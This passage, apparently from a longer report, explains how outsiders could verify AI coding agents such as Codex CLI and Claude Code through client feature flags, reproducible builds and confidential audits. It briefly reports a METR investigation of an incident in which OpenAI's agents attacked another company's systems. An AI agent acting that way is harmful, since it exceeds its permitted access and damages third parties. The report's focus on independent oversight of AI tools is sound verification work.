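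Outsiders could compare the announced tests with the feature flags in the client and the flag values that different accounts receive. An active flag that matches no announcement would be a reason to ask questions, though many flags only control a gradual release. Tests that run entirely on a server would leave no flag in the client. Researchers might still notice that two accounts get different results, but a model's answers vary anyway, so they would need many trials to show that a test was the cause.

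### Reproducible builds

Publishing source code doesn't prove that the program people download was built from it. If the build is reproducible, anyone can check by compiling the source with the same tools and settings and comparing hashes to confirm that the resulting file is identical to the download. The comparison has to exclude the developer's digital signature, because outsiders can't recreate it.

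For an open agent such as Codex CLI, this would let one careful researcher check the program on behalf of everyone who installs it. It would rule out hidden functions in the download that are missing from the source. It wouldn't show that anyone had read the source carefully, and it couldn't cover instructions the program fetches from a server after it starts.

The method takes work to set up, because build tools often insert dates or folder names that change the result. Outsiders also can't use it directly while the source is private, so the developer would need to let someone trusted see the code.

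### Confidential audit

An auditor can examine material that a developer won't publish, including server code and stored data. For the marked date line, an auditor could have found out how Anthropic's servers used the markers and how long they kept them, neither of which could be learned from reading the client.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what access on a developer's premises can involve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and its plans for fixing the problem were out of scope. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

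The visit was initially two days long, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of records after they pointed out that the earlier set was incomplete. Their published report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such details help readers judge how independent a confidential audit was, but readers can't check the findings against the records, so they have to trust the auditor.

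An auditor could build the client from the private source and publish the file's hash, which would let every user confirm that they have the program the auditor examined. Claude Code often has several releases a week, so the auditor would have to repeat this for each one, probably with software that flags changes to prompts, permissions and network traffic for a person to read.
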